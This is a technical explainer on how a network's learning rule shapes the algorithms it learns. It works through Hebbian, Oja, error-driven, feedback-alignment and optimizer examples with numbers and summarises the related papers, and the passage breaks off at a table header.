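# How a neural network's learning rule relates to the algorithms and strategies it learns

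## Learning rule, learned algorithm and strategy: what the terms mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers set the weights using a learning rule, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts them in response to data until the network performs well. The trained network can then add numbers, translate sentences or pick moves in a game, following steps that nobody wrote and that are not part of the learning rule. How far the learning rule determines those steps is an open question in machine learning and neuroscience. It also matters to AI safety researchers, who want to know what a system is doing before anyone relies on it.

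*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". This is true of the procedure a network learns, which researchers have to discover after training. As a general claim it is slightly too strong, because people also choose the training data and the score that training is meant to improve, and these choices exclude most of what a network could end up doing.

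### Weights, activations and the forward pass

A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and, in most designs, passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Activations change with every input, whereas weights change during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. A forward pass is one run from input to output with the weights fixed. A language model makes one forward pass for each word, or piece of a word, that it writes. Researchers call a pattern of activations a representation when it carries information that later layers use, such as the position of a ball on a screen.

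Training also needs an objective, a quantity to push down (prediction error, for example) or up (reward in a game). Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, characterize a deep learning system by four components: an architecture, which is the layout of the units and the functions they compute; a dataset; a task, meaning an objective $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ that depends on the full list of weights $\theta$; and a learning rule. Their example of a learning rule is

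$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

The rule moves the weights a small step opposite to the direction in which the objective rises fastest. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Simon and colleagues count the random starting weights as part of the learning rule. Separating the two makes comparisons between rules cleaner, because the same equation can produce different networks from different starting weights. Simon and colleagues' definition also covers only rules that use a gradient. Basic Hebbian plasticity strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together, and needs no error signal. To cover both kinds, a learning rule can be defined as the procedure that turns data, activations and any error signal into weight changes.

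### Backpropagation, gradient descent and the optimizer

People often use "backpropagation" to mean the whole process of training, but training involves three separate jobs. A network with one weight, $w$, that outputs $w$ times its input is enough to show them separately. If the input is 2, the target output is 6 and the weight starts at 1, the forward pass gives 2. With squared error as the objective, the error is $(2-6)^2 = 16$, and its slope with respect to the weight is $2 \times (2-6) \times 2 = -16$. A tiny increase in the weight therefore lowers the error by about sixteen times that amount.

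Backpropagation computes the slope for each weight but doesn't change the weights. A large network can have billions of weights, and a weight in an early layer affects the output only through the layers after it. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time, starting from the output, and reuses each layer's derivatives for the layer before. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient, which is the set of slopes for all the weights.

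Gradient descent subtracts the slope times the learning rate from the weight. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.05$, the weight goes from 1 to 1.8, and the error falls from 16 to 5.76. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes the slope from a randomly chosen example or small batch at each step instead of the whole dataset.

An optimizer is whatever turns a gradient into a weight change, so plain gradient descent is the simplest one. Adam, a very popular alternative, takes the same gradient and modifies the step. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients ($m$) and one of their squares ($v$), and changes the weight by

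$$\Delta w = -\eta \, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

The hats show that both averages have been corrected for starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step the corrected averages are −16 and 256, so the fraction is −1 and the weight moves from 1 to 1.05. With the same learning rate, gradient descent moved it to 1.8. If the slope were a hundred times steeper, gradient descent would move the weight a hundred times as far, but Adam would still move it by 0.05.

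Over a long run, Adam gives smaller learning rates to weights with a history of large gradients and larger ones to weights with a history of small gradients, as *Population synthesis of Galactic pulsars with machine learning* (2024), an astronomy paper, explains in describing its training method. Adam also has a memory, which plain gradient descent lacks. *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* (2025), a paper on training networks of brain-like spiking units, points out that gradient descent can therefore work from the sum of the gradients over a sequence, while Adam cannot, because its two running averages depend on each gradient in turn.

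The term "back-propagation" has long been used loosely. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, gave it two meanings, a method for calculating derivatives and a training algorithm that uses them, and noted that other optimization methods can use the same derivatives. *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) likewise reserves the rigorous sense for the computation of gradients. The strict sense makes it easier to compare methods. For example, *A Theoretical Framework for Inference Learning* (2022) includes methods labelled BP-SGD and BP-Adam. Both compute gradients by backpropagation, so a difference between their results has to come from how they use those gradients to update the weights.

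In the one-weight network, the choice of optimizer hardly matters. Either one brings the weight close to 3, and the network then triples its input. The update equations contain no reference to tripling. The 3 comes from the data, and the architecture only allows the network to multiply its input by a constant. The choice of optimizer matters once more than one setting of the weights fits the data. For example, if the network multiplies its input by the sum of two weights, then 1 and 2 fit, as do 0 and 3, or −7 and 10. Gradient descent always changes these two weights by equal amounts, so it ends at 1 and 2 if it starts from 0 and 1, and at 1.5 and 1.5 if it starts from 0.5 and 0.5.

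All of those pairs triple the input. Large networks have far more ways to fit their training data, and these can differ in the steps they carry out and in their answers to new inputs. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it tend toward one solution over others that fit the training data equally well.

### A student, her synapses and her flashcards

Suppose a student is preparing for an arithmetic test. As she practises, synapses in her brain change strength. When she works through a sum, she adds the units, carries, and moves on to the tens. She also decides to revise with flashcards. In ordinary speech, any of these could describe how she is learning arithmetic, but they are different kinds of thing.

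| | What changes | When | What computes the change | In the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | The weights | During training, between forward passes | Training software outside the network (in a brain, processes at and around the synapse) | Synapses change strength |
| Learned algorithm | The activations | During forward passes, at fixed weights | The trained network | She adds column by column and carries |
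| Strategy | The course of action on a whole problem | Over several steps | The whole system, drawing on what it has already done or written | She decides to use flashcards |

An artificial network's learning rule determines how its weights change during training. Once training ends, engineers can delete the software that computes those changes, and a network trained to add numbers can still add them. A learned algorithm is the step-by-step procedure that the trained network carries out, with the weights determining which activations follow from which. A strategy is a way of tackling a whole problem over several steps, and a system may choose it, vary it and sometimes describe it. For example, a language model follows a strategy when it uses hundreds of forward passes to write out a plan and then work through it.

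The student can report her strategy but not the rule that her synapses follow, which works just as well without her knowing it. It is less clear whether she can report how she adds. She can recite the carrying procedure that her teacher taught her, but her brain may not do exactly that when she adds 47 and 38.

Her actions at one of these levels can affect another. When she chooses flashcards, she changes what her synapses respond to but not how they respond. Similarly, when a game-playing agent trains on its own play, its moves determine the training data but don't change the learning rule its programmers wrote.

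The comparison has limits. A teacher showed the student how to carry, whereas a network that learns to add may see only sums and answers. Her synapses also keep changing while she adds, and a trained network's weights normally do not. A language model can still get better at a task after a few examples in its input. Researchers call this in-context learning, but it counts as part of a learned algorithm because only the activations have changed.

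### Marr's levels, applied twice

The word "algorithm" is ambiguous here, because a training method is an algorithm and a trained network also carries one out. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing any information-processing system at three levels, which can help sort claims about algorithms. The computational level, despite its name, describes the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level describes the representations it uses and the steps it takes. The implementation level describes the physical parts or software that carry out those steps.

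He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate the levels of goal, algorithm and physical implementation with a supermarket cash register. Its goal is to add. It could represent numbers in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and in decimal it can add from the last digits and carry. Either mechanical parts or silicon can perform these steps. A student doing addition has the same goal as the register and perhaps the same algorithm, implemented in neurons. A younger brother who counts up on his fingers has the same goal but uses a different algorithm.

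A claim at one level therefore need not settle what happens at the others. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that in language, code and mathematics, a network's behaviour can be explained partly by the symbolic system it approximates, even if its internal processing is not symbolic. Similarly, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses the levels in hindsight to make sense of conflicting accounts of networks that learn modular arithmetic.

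Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, applied Marr's scheme to the deep Q-network (DQN), a system that learned to play Atari games. They describe its goal as choosing actions that maximize reward, given what appears on the screen. At the algorithmic level they put Q-learning. This method estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. After a move, it nudges the estimate for action $a$ in situation $s$ towards

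$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

which is the reward $r$ just received plus the best estimate available in the next situation $s'$, with a discount $\gamma$ for delay. At the implementation level they put the network's architecture, the optimizer and settings such as the learning rate.

That analysis concerns only how the agent learns. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, object that such uses of the levels are "orthogonal" to what the trained network represents and what algorithm it has learned. One can also apply the levels to the trained network, but they argue that without a way to interpret it, the result is trivial: the representations are lists of activations and the algorithm is the forward pass. Because this description is true of every network, it doesn't help explain any particular one.

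"Orthogonal" seems the right word, and the two papers do not really contradict each other. Hamrick and Mohamed offer their classification as one among several and invite disagreement. Still, "DQN's algorithm is Q-learning" can easily mislead. When the trained agent only plays, the network runs a forward pass and the program picks the action with the highest estimate, so no Q-learning takes place. The term "Q-learning" also does not describe how the layers compute those estimates.

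Critics had complained that DQN does not really know what a paddle or a ball is in the game *Breakout*. Hamrick and Mohamed find two complaints here. One is about the goal, which rewards points and not the discovery of objects. The other is about the implementation, since a convolutional network (a standard design for images) may be poorly suited to representing discrete objects. The criticism could also mean that the trained network contains no activations that track the paddle. People can debate the goal or the architecture without training an agent, but checking for such activations requires looking inside a trained one.

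When Hamrick and Mohamed reapply the levels to one component of DQN, its visual system, they list the feedforward convolutional network at the algorithmic level. An engineer chose that network design too, so narrowing the analysis to a component still does not identify a learned algorithm.

The fit with Marr's levels is loose in other ways too. A learning rule as defined above spans two of Hamrick and Mohamed's levels, because Q-learning is on one and the optimizer is on the other. Hamrick and Mohamed also mention a proposal by Tomaso Poggio, Marr's early collaborator, to make learning a level of its own. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that algorithm and implementation are harder to separate in neural networks. In the one-weight network above, for example, the number 3 is both the procedure and the part that carries it out.

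### A mechanics of training and a biology of trained networks

Research has divided along similar lines. Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the activations and weights of trained networks to work out what the networks compute. Simon and colleagues propose a counterpart for training called "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how architecture, data, objective and learning rule together affect the way weights change, much as classical mechanics describes how bodies move under forces. The theory would make falsifiable numerical predictions, mostly about coarse quantities such as a network's overall error. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and leave room for a psychology that studies a model's capabilities, personality and goals.

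They are optimistic because researchers know the equations of motion, which people wrote, and can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. The obstacle is that the components interact nonlinearly in a very large number of dimensions.

Simon and colleagues argue against a single theory of the learning rule and the learned algorithm, because functions that mean something to people resist mathematical description. Nobody can write down a formula that separates dogs from cats given the pixel values, which is why people train networks to do it. A theory of how weights change during training is therefore too low-level to establish by itself what a mechanism means. Interpretability can address meaning, but it still relies more on human judgement than on compact laws. Simon and colleagues hope the two fields will help each other. Theorists could check assumptions that interpretability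 researchers rely on, for example that features of the input correspond to directions in activation space, or that a mechanism sits in a small part of the network. Interpretability researchers, in turn, supply well-defined discoveries for theorists to explain.

This is more a research programme than a result. The open problems that Simon and colleagues list include formally defining the features that networks learn and explaining why Adam and Muon, a newer optimizer, consistently outperform SGD on large language models. Their comparison with Marr is also shaky. They liken the physics of deep learning to his implementation level, an analogy they call rough. That level describes what physically carries out the student's addition now, not how her synapses came to be that way.

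Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most interpretability research asks which computations a model performs and seldom why those computations developed during training. They add that most circuit studies examine one model, often at a single checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training). Such a study can describe a learned algorithm well and still give almost no evidence about what the learning rule contributed, because it includes no network with a different training history for comparison.

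Biderman and colleagues propose measuring progress by three abilities, in rising order of difficulty: predicting a property of a network from its training set-up, redirecting a training run that is heading toward an undesirable result, and designing training that reliably produces a chosen property. The first is already routine for overall prediction error, because scaling laws relate that error to model size and computing budget. Some researchers have extended such forecasts to benchmark scores. Forecasting which procedure a network will learn is harder, because two networks with the same error may compute their outputs in different ways.

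Interpretability researchers often describe a learned procedure as a circuit, which is a set of network components and connections that together produce some behaviour. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or weights, made to see what depends on them.

Davies and Khakzar give examples of probing and intervention. A probe might predict each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. To intervene, researchers might run the model on "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", where the natural continuation is "ley". They would then copy a circuit's output from that run into a run on an unrelated sentence and check whether the model now predicts "ley" there. The probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. The intervention tests more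 directly whether the network uses the information, though other parts of the network might have had the same effect.

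## What Hebbian and error-driven rules lead a network to learn

Predicting what a large network will learn is hard, but the calculation for a single unit with two inputs fits on a page. That calculation shows how two learning rules can produce different weights from the same inputs.

### Hebb's rule and Oja's correction

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed the idea behind Hebbian plasticity in 1949 without giving an equation. Later researchers wrote it as a product of the activities at the two ends of a connection. For a unit that outputs $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the plain Hebbian update is

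$$\Delta w_i = \eta \, y \, x_i$$

A weight rises when its input and the unit's output have the same sign, and falls when the signs differ. Nothing in the formula stops this process. A larger weight produces a larger output, which in turn produces a larger change in the weight. Baldi and Sadowski (2015), in *A Theory of Local Learning, the Learning Channel*, calculate the growth by averaging the update over each pass through the data:

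$$\mathbf{w}(k) = (I + \eta C)^k \, \mathbf{w}(0)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}(k)$ is the list of weights after $k$ passes, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $C$ holds the average product of each pair of inputs. If the inputs average zero, these products are their variances and covariances. If the inputs are also independent, each weight grows by a constant percentage per pass. For an input with variance 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight grows by 30% per pass, or almost fourteenfold in ten passes.

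Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, analysed a unit whose weights cannot grow in this way. The rule that now carries his name adds a decay term:

$$\Delta w_i = \eta \, (y \, x_i - y^2 w_i)$$

The decay increases with the square of the output, so it catches up with the growth. On average, the two cancel only when $C\mathbf{w}$ points along the same line as $\mathbf{w}$, which makes $\mathbf{w}$ an eigenvector of $C$. The weight vector settles on the eigenvector along which the inputs vary most, the first principal component, and ends with length 1.

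*Hebbian Inspecificity in the Oja Model* (2008) gives an intuitive explanation of why the weight vector converges to the direction of greatest variance. Each input pulls the weight vector toward its own line, and pulls harder when the output is larger. Inputs closer to the vector's direction produce larger outputs, so as the vector nears the long axis of the data, inputs along that axis pull harder than the rest. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022) adds that this convergence requires mild conditions on how the learning rate changes over time.

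### Two rules on the same two inputs

Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each have mean 0 and variance 3, and their covariance is 1. They tend to rise and fall together, so their variance is greatest along the direction $(1, 1)$, where it is $(3 + 3 + 2)/2 = 4$, and least along $(1, -1)$, where it is $(3 + 3 - 2)/2 = 2$. The unit's task is to output the difference $t = x_1 - x_2$.

Gradient descent on half the squared error gives an update known as the delta rule:

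$$\Delta w_i = \eta \, (t - y) \, x_i$$

The table follows the averaged updates from starting weights of $(1, 0)$, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Rule | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Hebb | (17.6, 11.4) | (437.5, 399.2) | None: keeps growing, ever closer to the line of (1, 1) |
| Oja | (0.78, 0.62) | (0.72, 0.70) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Gradient descent | (0.95, −0.94) | (0.99, −0.99) | (1, −1) |

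Oja's rule ends with an output proportional to $x_1 + x_2$. This is uncorrelated with the target, $x_1 - x_2$, because their product is $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which averages $3 - 3 = 0$. As a prediction of the target, the output has a mean squared error of 8, compared with 4 for a unit that always outputs zero and 0 for a unit trained by gradient descent. Rescaling the output can't bring its error below 4, because the best multiple of it is zero.

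Unlike gradient descent, Oja's rule uses only the inputs, the output and the weights, so changing the target does not change its result. Changing the covariance from 1 to −1 does, because the inputs then vary most along $(1, -1)$ and Oja's rule ends in that direction. Gradient descent still ends at $(1, -1)$, as before. The two rules then agree on the direction, but only because the task happens to depend on the most variable feature of the inputs.

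Baldi and Sadowski consider a supervised version of Hebb's rule, in which training holds the output at the target value and the update becomes $\eta \, t \, x_i$. In the example, the average update is $\eta \times (2, -2)$, so the weights grow in exactly the right direction, although again without limit. The earlier failure therefore does not come from the Hebbian product itself. The supervised version would still go wrong on other targets. If the target were $x_1$ alone, the average update would be $\eta \times (3, 1)$, which gives weight to $x_2$ only because $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$. The delta rule avoids this by subtracting the unit's current prediction from the target, and it ends at $(1, 0)$.

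The example also puts Oja's rule at a disadvantage by allowing only one unit. Sanger's rule, which extends Oja's to several outputs, would recover both directions with two outputs, and an error-driven layer on top could then read off the difference. Learning without a target is most harmful when a layer has to discard information.

### Whether "Hebbian" is a precise class

Baldi and Sadowski argue that the word "Hebbian" mixes two separate ideas. One is locality, meaning that a connection changes using only information available at that connection. The other is correlation between the activities at its two ends. A local rule doesn't have to be a simple correlation, and it can use a target if the target is available at the unit.

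Baldi and Sadowski classify even Oja's rule, a standard example of Hebbian learning, as "local, but not Hebbian". Its decay term multiplies three local quantities ($y$, $y$ and $w_i$), and the widest definition of "Hebbian" they consider allows products of only two. Backpropagation changes each weight by the product of the activity at one end and an error signal at the other, so it may qualify as Hebbian if that error signal counts as local. Baldi and Sadowski recommend dropping the label and specifying which variables are local and how the rule combines them. Researchers still routinely call Oja's rule Hebbian, which does little harm when they also give the equation.

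A learning rule can be both Hebbian and gradient-based. The plain Hebbian update is a gradient step that increases the squared output. *Hebbian Learning with Gradients* (Miconi, 2021) constructs artificial objectives whose gradients reproduce the plain Hebbian update and Oja's, so that standard deep learning software can run them. The label "Hebbian" becomes even less precise when networks trained by other rules show weight changes that look Hebbian, or when an architecture applies Hebbian updates during a forward pass. For predicting what a network will learn, it is more useful to know whether, and in what form, information about the target reaches the weight.

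Baldi and Sadowski conclude that a deep network trained only with local learning rules can form interesting representations but cannot learn complex input-output functions, even when its top layer is given targets. The lower layers also need a channel that brings them information about the targets. *Rethinking Hebbian Principle* (2025) raises a separate problem with Oja's rule, which is hard to apply directly to multilayer networks because it does not account for their complex nonlinear transformations.

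Miconi trained a three-layer convolutional network with a Hebbian rule on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then fitted a simple classifier to each layer's activations. Classification accuracy fell from 49.4% at the first layer to 45.3% at the second and 34.5% at the third. A first layer with random weights gave 43%. The higher layers had learned bigger edge detectors and blobs instead of more complex shapes. When Miconi made the activations denser and pruned connections between layers, the higher layers became more informative than the first, so the decline came from the Hebbian rule in combination with a particular architecture.

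### Rules between Hebb and backpropagation

Backpropagation sends error signals down through the same weights that carry activations up. Many neuroscientists doubt that brains can do this, because a synapse carrying signals backward would need to match the strength of another one carrying them forward. Several rules relax this requirement. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*, write them in a common form. Leaving out scaling constants, the update for one training example in a network with a single output is

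$$\Delta W^{\ell} = \eta \, e \, \mathbf{g}^{\ell+1} (\mathbf{a}^{\ell})^{\top}$$

Here $W^\ell$ holds the weights from layer $\ell$ to the next, $\mathbf{a}^\ell$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$, and $e$ is the target minus the output. The signal $\mathbf{g}^{\ell+1}$ determines how strongly the error affects each unit in the next layer. The rules differ in how they compute this signal:

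| Rule | Signal to layer $\ell$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $\mathbf{g}^\ell = \phi'(\mathbf{h}^\ell) \odot (W^\ell)^\top \mathbf{g}^{\ell+1}$ |
| Feedback alignment | $\mathbf{g}^\ell = \phi'(\mathbf{h}^\ell) \odot (B^\ell)^\top \mathbf{g}^{\ell+1}$ |
| Direct feedback alignment | $\mathbf{g}^\ell = \phi'(\mathbf{h}^\ell) \odot \mathbf{z}^\ell$ |
| Error-modulated Hebb | $\mathbf{g}^\ell = e \, \mathbf{a}^\ell$ |

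In these formulas, $\mathbf{h}^\ell$ is the total input to each unit, $\phi'$ is the slope of the unit's nonlinear function, and $\odot$ means unit-by-unit multiplication. Feedback alignment replaces the forward weights in the backward pass with fixed random weights $B^\ell$. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each layer through that layer's own fixed random weights $\mathbf{z}^\ell$. In all four cases, the last layer learns by the delta rule.

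Substituting the error-modulated Hebbian signal into the common form gives

$$\Delta W^{\ell} = \eta \, e^2 \, \mathbf{a}^{\ell+1} (\mathbf{a}^{\ell})^{\top}$$

This rule multiplies the plain Hebbian product by the squared error, so the hidden weights stop growing once the network fits its data. But squaring removes the error's sign, so outputs that are too high or too low by the same amount change the hidden weights identically. The target affects how much these weights change on an example, but not whether they increase or decrease.

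Surprisingly, random feedback works. In one example, a network has a single hidden unit and outputs $v \times u \times x$. The input is always 1, the target is 2, and the weights start at $u = 0$ and $v = -0.5$. Gradient descent changes $u$ by $\eta e v$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $e$ is the target minus the output. Feedback alignment instead changes $u$ by $\eta e b$, where $b$ is a fixed random weight, here 1. Both rules change $v$ by $\eta e u$.

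With a learning rate of 0.1, feedback alignment first increases the error, from 2 to about 2.23 in three steps, because it raises $u$ while $v$ is still negative. But a positive $u$ pushes $v$ upward. By the sixth step, the forward weight $v$ is positive, like the random feedback weight $b$, so from then on the feedback moves $u$ in the right direction. Under gradient descent, $u$ becomes negative at once and $v$ stays negative. Both networks end up doubling their input, but their hidden units respond with opposite signs.

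*Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (Lv, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general condition as $\mathbf{e}^\top W B \mathbf{e} > 0$ on average, where $\mathbf{e}$ is the list of output errors. In the example, this means that $v$ and $b$ have the same sign. The paper also reports that feedback alignment matches backpropagation in simpler fully connected networks but performs notably worse in deeper convolutional ones.

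### What changes in very wide networks

Bordelon and Pehlevan compare these rules in the limit of infinitely many units per layer, where the effects of random starting weights average out and exact equations become possible. Their main tool is a table of numbers called the effective neural tangent kernel, $K$. It records how much learning from one example changes the output on another:

$$\frac{d f_\mu}{dt} = \sum_\nu e_\nu K_{\mu\nu}$$

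where $f_\mu$ is the output on example $\mu$ and $e_\nu$ is the error on example $\nu$. A learning rule affects the network's outputs only through $K$, so two rules with the same $K$ throughout training produce the same function.

In the lazy regime, the hidden features barely change and $K$ stays fixed. Every layer contributes to $K$ under gradient descent, but only the features of the last hidden layer contribute under direct feedback alignment and error-modulated Hebb. Feedback alignment shrinks a layer's contribution by another factor of $\rho$ for each step down from the top, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the feedback weights and the initial forward weights. The usual version has $\rho = 0$, which makes it indistinguishable in this regime from training the last layer alone.

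In the rich regime, the hidden features change. Random feedback can then align with the true gradient, as in the one-unit example, and feedback alignment learns differently. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained a two-layer network with 2,000 hidden units on ten random inputs. Feedback alignment started with the worst match between $K$ and the targets but finished with a better match than gradient descent did.

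They also solve a two-layer linear network exactly. Let $H$ measure how strongly the hidden features line up with the target, starting from 1, and let $s$ be the target's size times a number that sets how rich the training is. The final values are

$$H = \sqrt{1 + s^2} \quad \text{(gradient descent)}, \qquad H = 1 + a^2 \quad \text{(feedback alignment)}$$

where $a$ solves $\tfrac{1}{2}a^3 + (1+\rho)a = s$. At $s = 2$, the formulas give 2.24 for gradient descent, 2.39 for feedback alignment with unrelated feedback ($\rho = 0$), and 1.72 when the feedback weights start as copies of the forward weights ($\rho = 1$). Feedback that starts out closer to backpropagation's therefore changes the features less, probably because the error falls faster and drives the hidden weights for a shorter time. At $s = 10$, the order changes: gradient descent reaches 10.0, against 7.1 and 6.0. Even in this very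 simple network, which rule learns the most task-related features depends on the training regime.

Error-modulated Hebb differs from the other rules in both regimes. In the linear network that Bordelon and Pehlevan solved, the hidden activity for each example grows but does not turn toward the target. More generally, the rule does most of its task-relevant learning in the last layer, which is consistent with the missing sign in its update. Bordelon and Pehlevan applied their theory only to fully connected networks and small datasets, and left open how well networks trained by the different rules generalize in the rich regime.

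### Equal training error, different representations

Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020), in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, studied a continuous range of rules. Their linear network, which had 32 hidden units, learned which of 15 properties belong to each of eight plants and animals, such as an oak, a rose, a robin and a salmon. The properties formed a hierarchy of broad and narrow categories, but the inputs did not reflect this hierarchy because each item had its own input unit.

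Two numbers specify each rule. One, $\gamma$, sets the strength of feedback from the output to the hidden layer in an error-driven update. With $\mathbf{y}$ as the correct output and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ as the network's, that update is

$$\Delta W_1 \propto W_2^\top (\mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}) \mathbf{x}^\top$$

$$\Delta W_2 \propto (\mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}) \mathbf{x}^\top W_1^\top + \gamma (\mathbf{y}\mathbf{y}^\top - \hat{\mathbf{y}}\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\top) W_2$$

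As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the rule becomes gradient descent. At $\gamma = 1$ it is contrastive Hebbian learning, which compares the network's activity when the output is free with its activity when the output is held at the correct answer. The other number adds a term to the first layer, which is an Oja-style Hebbian term if the number is positive and an anti-Hebbian term, which weakens connections between units that are active together, if it is negative.

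Most of these rules brought the training error to zero, but in different ways. Networks trained with rules near gradient descent learned broad distinctions, such as plant versus animal, well before narrow ones, as children tend to. They also made temporary errors resembling a child's belief that worms have bones. With a strong Hebbian term, the network learned quickly, but its hidden representations no longer reflected the hierarchy. The two-input example suggests that this happened because all the hierarchical structure was in the targets, which the Hebbian term does not use.

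The learning rule also affected how networks generalized, even when their training error was indistinguishable. Cao and colleagues taught each trained network that an oak has a new property, changing only the weights to a new output unit, and then checked which other items it predicted would have the property. After training by gradient descent, the predictions followed the hierarchy. With $\gamma = 1$ and a slight anti-Hebbian term, they did not, because sibling items such as oak and pine had acquired opposing representations.

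This result may not hold for other tasks. Cao and colleagues deliberately kept the hierarchy out of the inputs, and they note that Hebbian learning might also learn broad distinctions first if the inputs had the same hierarchy. Their rules also keep an error-driven term throughout, because Hebbian learning alone cannot reduce the error to zero.

### A 2026 comparison on audiovisual data

Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, tested a Hebbian rule on a more realistic task, the classification of video clips with sound. They used a version of Oja's rule for many units that also forbids negative weights:

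$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, z_j \Big( x_i - \sum_k z_k w_{ik} \Big)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ connects input $x_i$ to a unit with activation $z_j$, and the sum covers every unit in the layer, so each input's weights grow only from the part of that input the layer does not already account for. The comparison rules were backpropagation and a form of target propagation, which gives each layer its own target activations.

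After training the hidden layers, Inoue and colleagues froze them and fitted a separate classifier to a compressed code of the last hidden layer. They measured the classifier's accuracy and a "task-information cost", which is the information the code retains about the last hidden layer divided by the information it carries about the correct class. A lower cost means the code retains less irrelevant detail. The table gives accuracy for networks with five hidden layers, with the cost in brackets. The sparse networks kept about 10% of their connections.

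| Rule | AVE (28 classes) | Kinetics-Sounds (30 classes) | VGGSound100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian, sparse | 58.9% (22) | 60.1% (23) | 56.9% (21) |
| Backpropagation, sparse | 54.2% (344) | 62.0% (202) | 59.1% (189) |
| Target propagation, sparse | 52.9% (161) | 63.8% (89) | 57.2% (101) |
| Backpropagation, all connections | 62.5% (344) | 61.5% (215) | 62.7% (237) |

The Hebbian networks beat the other sparse networks on one dataset and trailed them on two. The pattern differed in networks with one hidden layer, where the Hebbian rule came last among the sparse methods on AVE and VGGSound100, and beat sparse backpropagation but not target propagation on Kinetics-Sounds. The Hebbian rule's cost was consistently lower. Across depths and datasets, sparse backpropagation's cost was on average 5.4 times as high, and target propagation's was 6.7 times as high.

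It is less clear that the Hebbian update caused this lower cost. With one hidden layer, backpropagation restricted to non-negative weights had costs of 18 to 22, close to the Hebbian rule's 12 to 21. The same restriction made five-layer backpropagation networks fail almost completely, so there is no comparable test at that depth. The Hebbian and unrestricted backpropagation networks also differed in input scaling, activation function and batch size. However, the classical Oja rule for several units reached 61.3% on VGGSound100 at a cost of 20 without the sparsity constraint, which suggests that the weight restriction is not the whole explanation.

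The audiovisual inputs were also useful features that large pretrained networks had already extracted. When Inoue and colleagues used raw pixels from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, backpropagation did better on both measures. It reached 96.5% accuracy at a cost of 9.3, while the Hebbian rule reached 91.7% at a cost of 12.1. With ten hidden layers, the Hebbian network's accuracy on VGGSound100 fell to between 7% and 10%. Inoue and colleagues attribute this drop to the combination of depth and compression, because earlier work had trained similar Hebbian networks with ten hidden layers without the compressed code.

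## How the choice of gradient optimizer selects among solutions

Hebbian and error-driven rules differ in the information that reaches a weight, whereas SGD, Adam and Muon all use the gradient and differ only in the step they compute from it. A network with more weights than training examples usually has a continuous range of settings that fit those examples equally well, like the pairs of weights that add up to 3. No training error remains at any of these settings, so training can stop at whichever one the optimizer's steps lead to.

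Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that in a convex problem, where the objective is shaped like a single bowl, the optimizer affects only the speed of convergence. They contrast this with neural networks, whose objectives have many separate minima. Early in training, the weights can still move from the neighbourhood of one minimum to that of another. Different optimizers take different paths, so they can end at different minima. The claim about convex problems holds only if the bowl has a single lowest point. If its bottom is a line, the optimizer can also affect which point on that line training reaches.

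### One data point, two perfect fits

Suppose a unit outputs $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with both weights starting at zero, and is trained on one example with input $(2, 1)$ and target 5. Any weights with $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$ fit this example perfectly.

Gradient descent on half the squared error changes the weights by $\eta e \, (2, 1)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $e$ is the target minus the output. The first weight always moves twice as far as the second, so the weights move along the line through the origin and $(2, 1)$. They stop at $(2, 1)$, where the output, $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1$, equals the target of 5.

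Sign descent is a simplified form of Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Here both weights rise together until they reach $(5/3, 5/3)$. Full Adam follows the same line, apart from the tiny effect of its constant $\epsilon$. The first weight's gradient is always twice the second's, but Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, which cancels the factor of two.

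| | Final weights | Output on (2, 1) | Output on (0, 3) | Length of weight vector | Largest weight |
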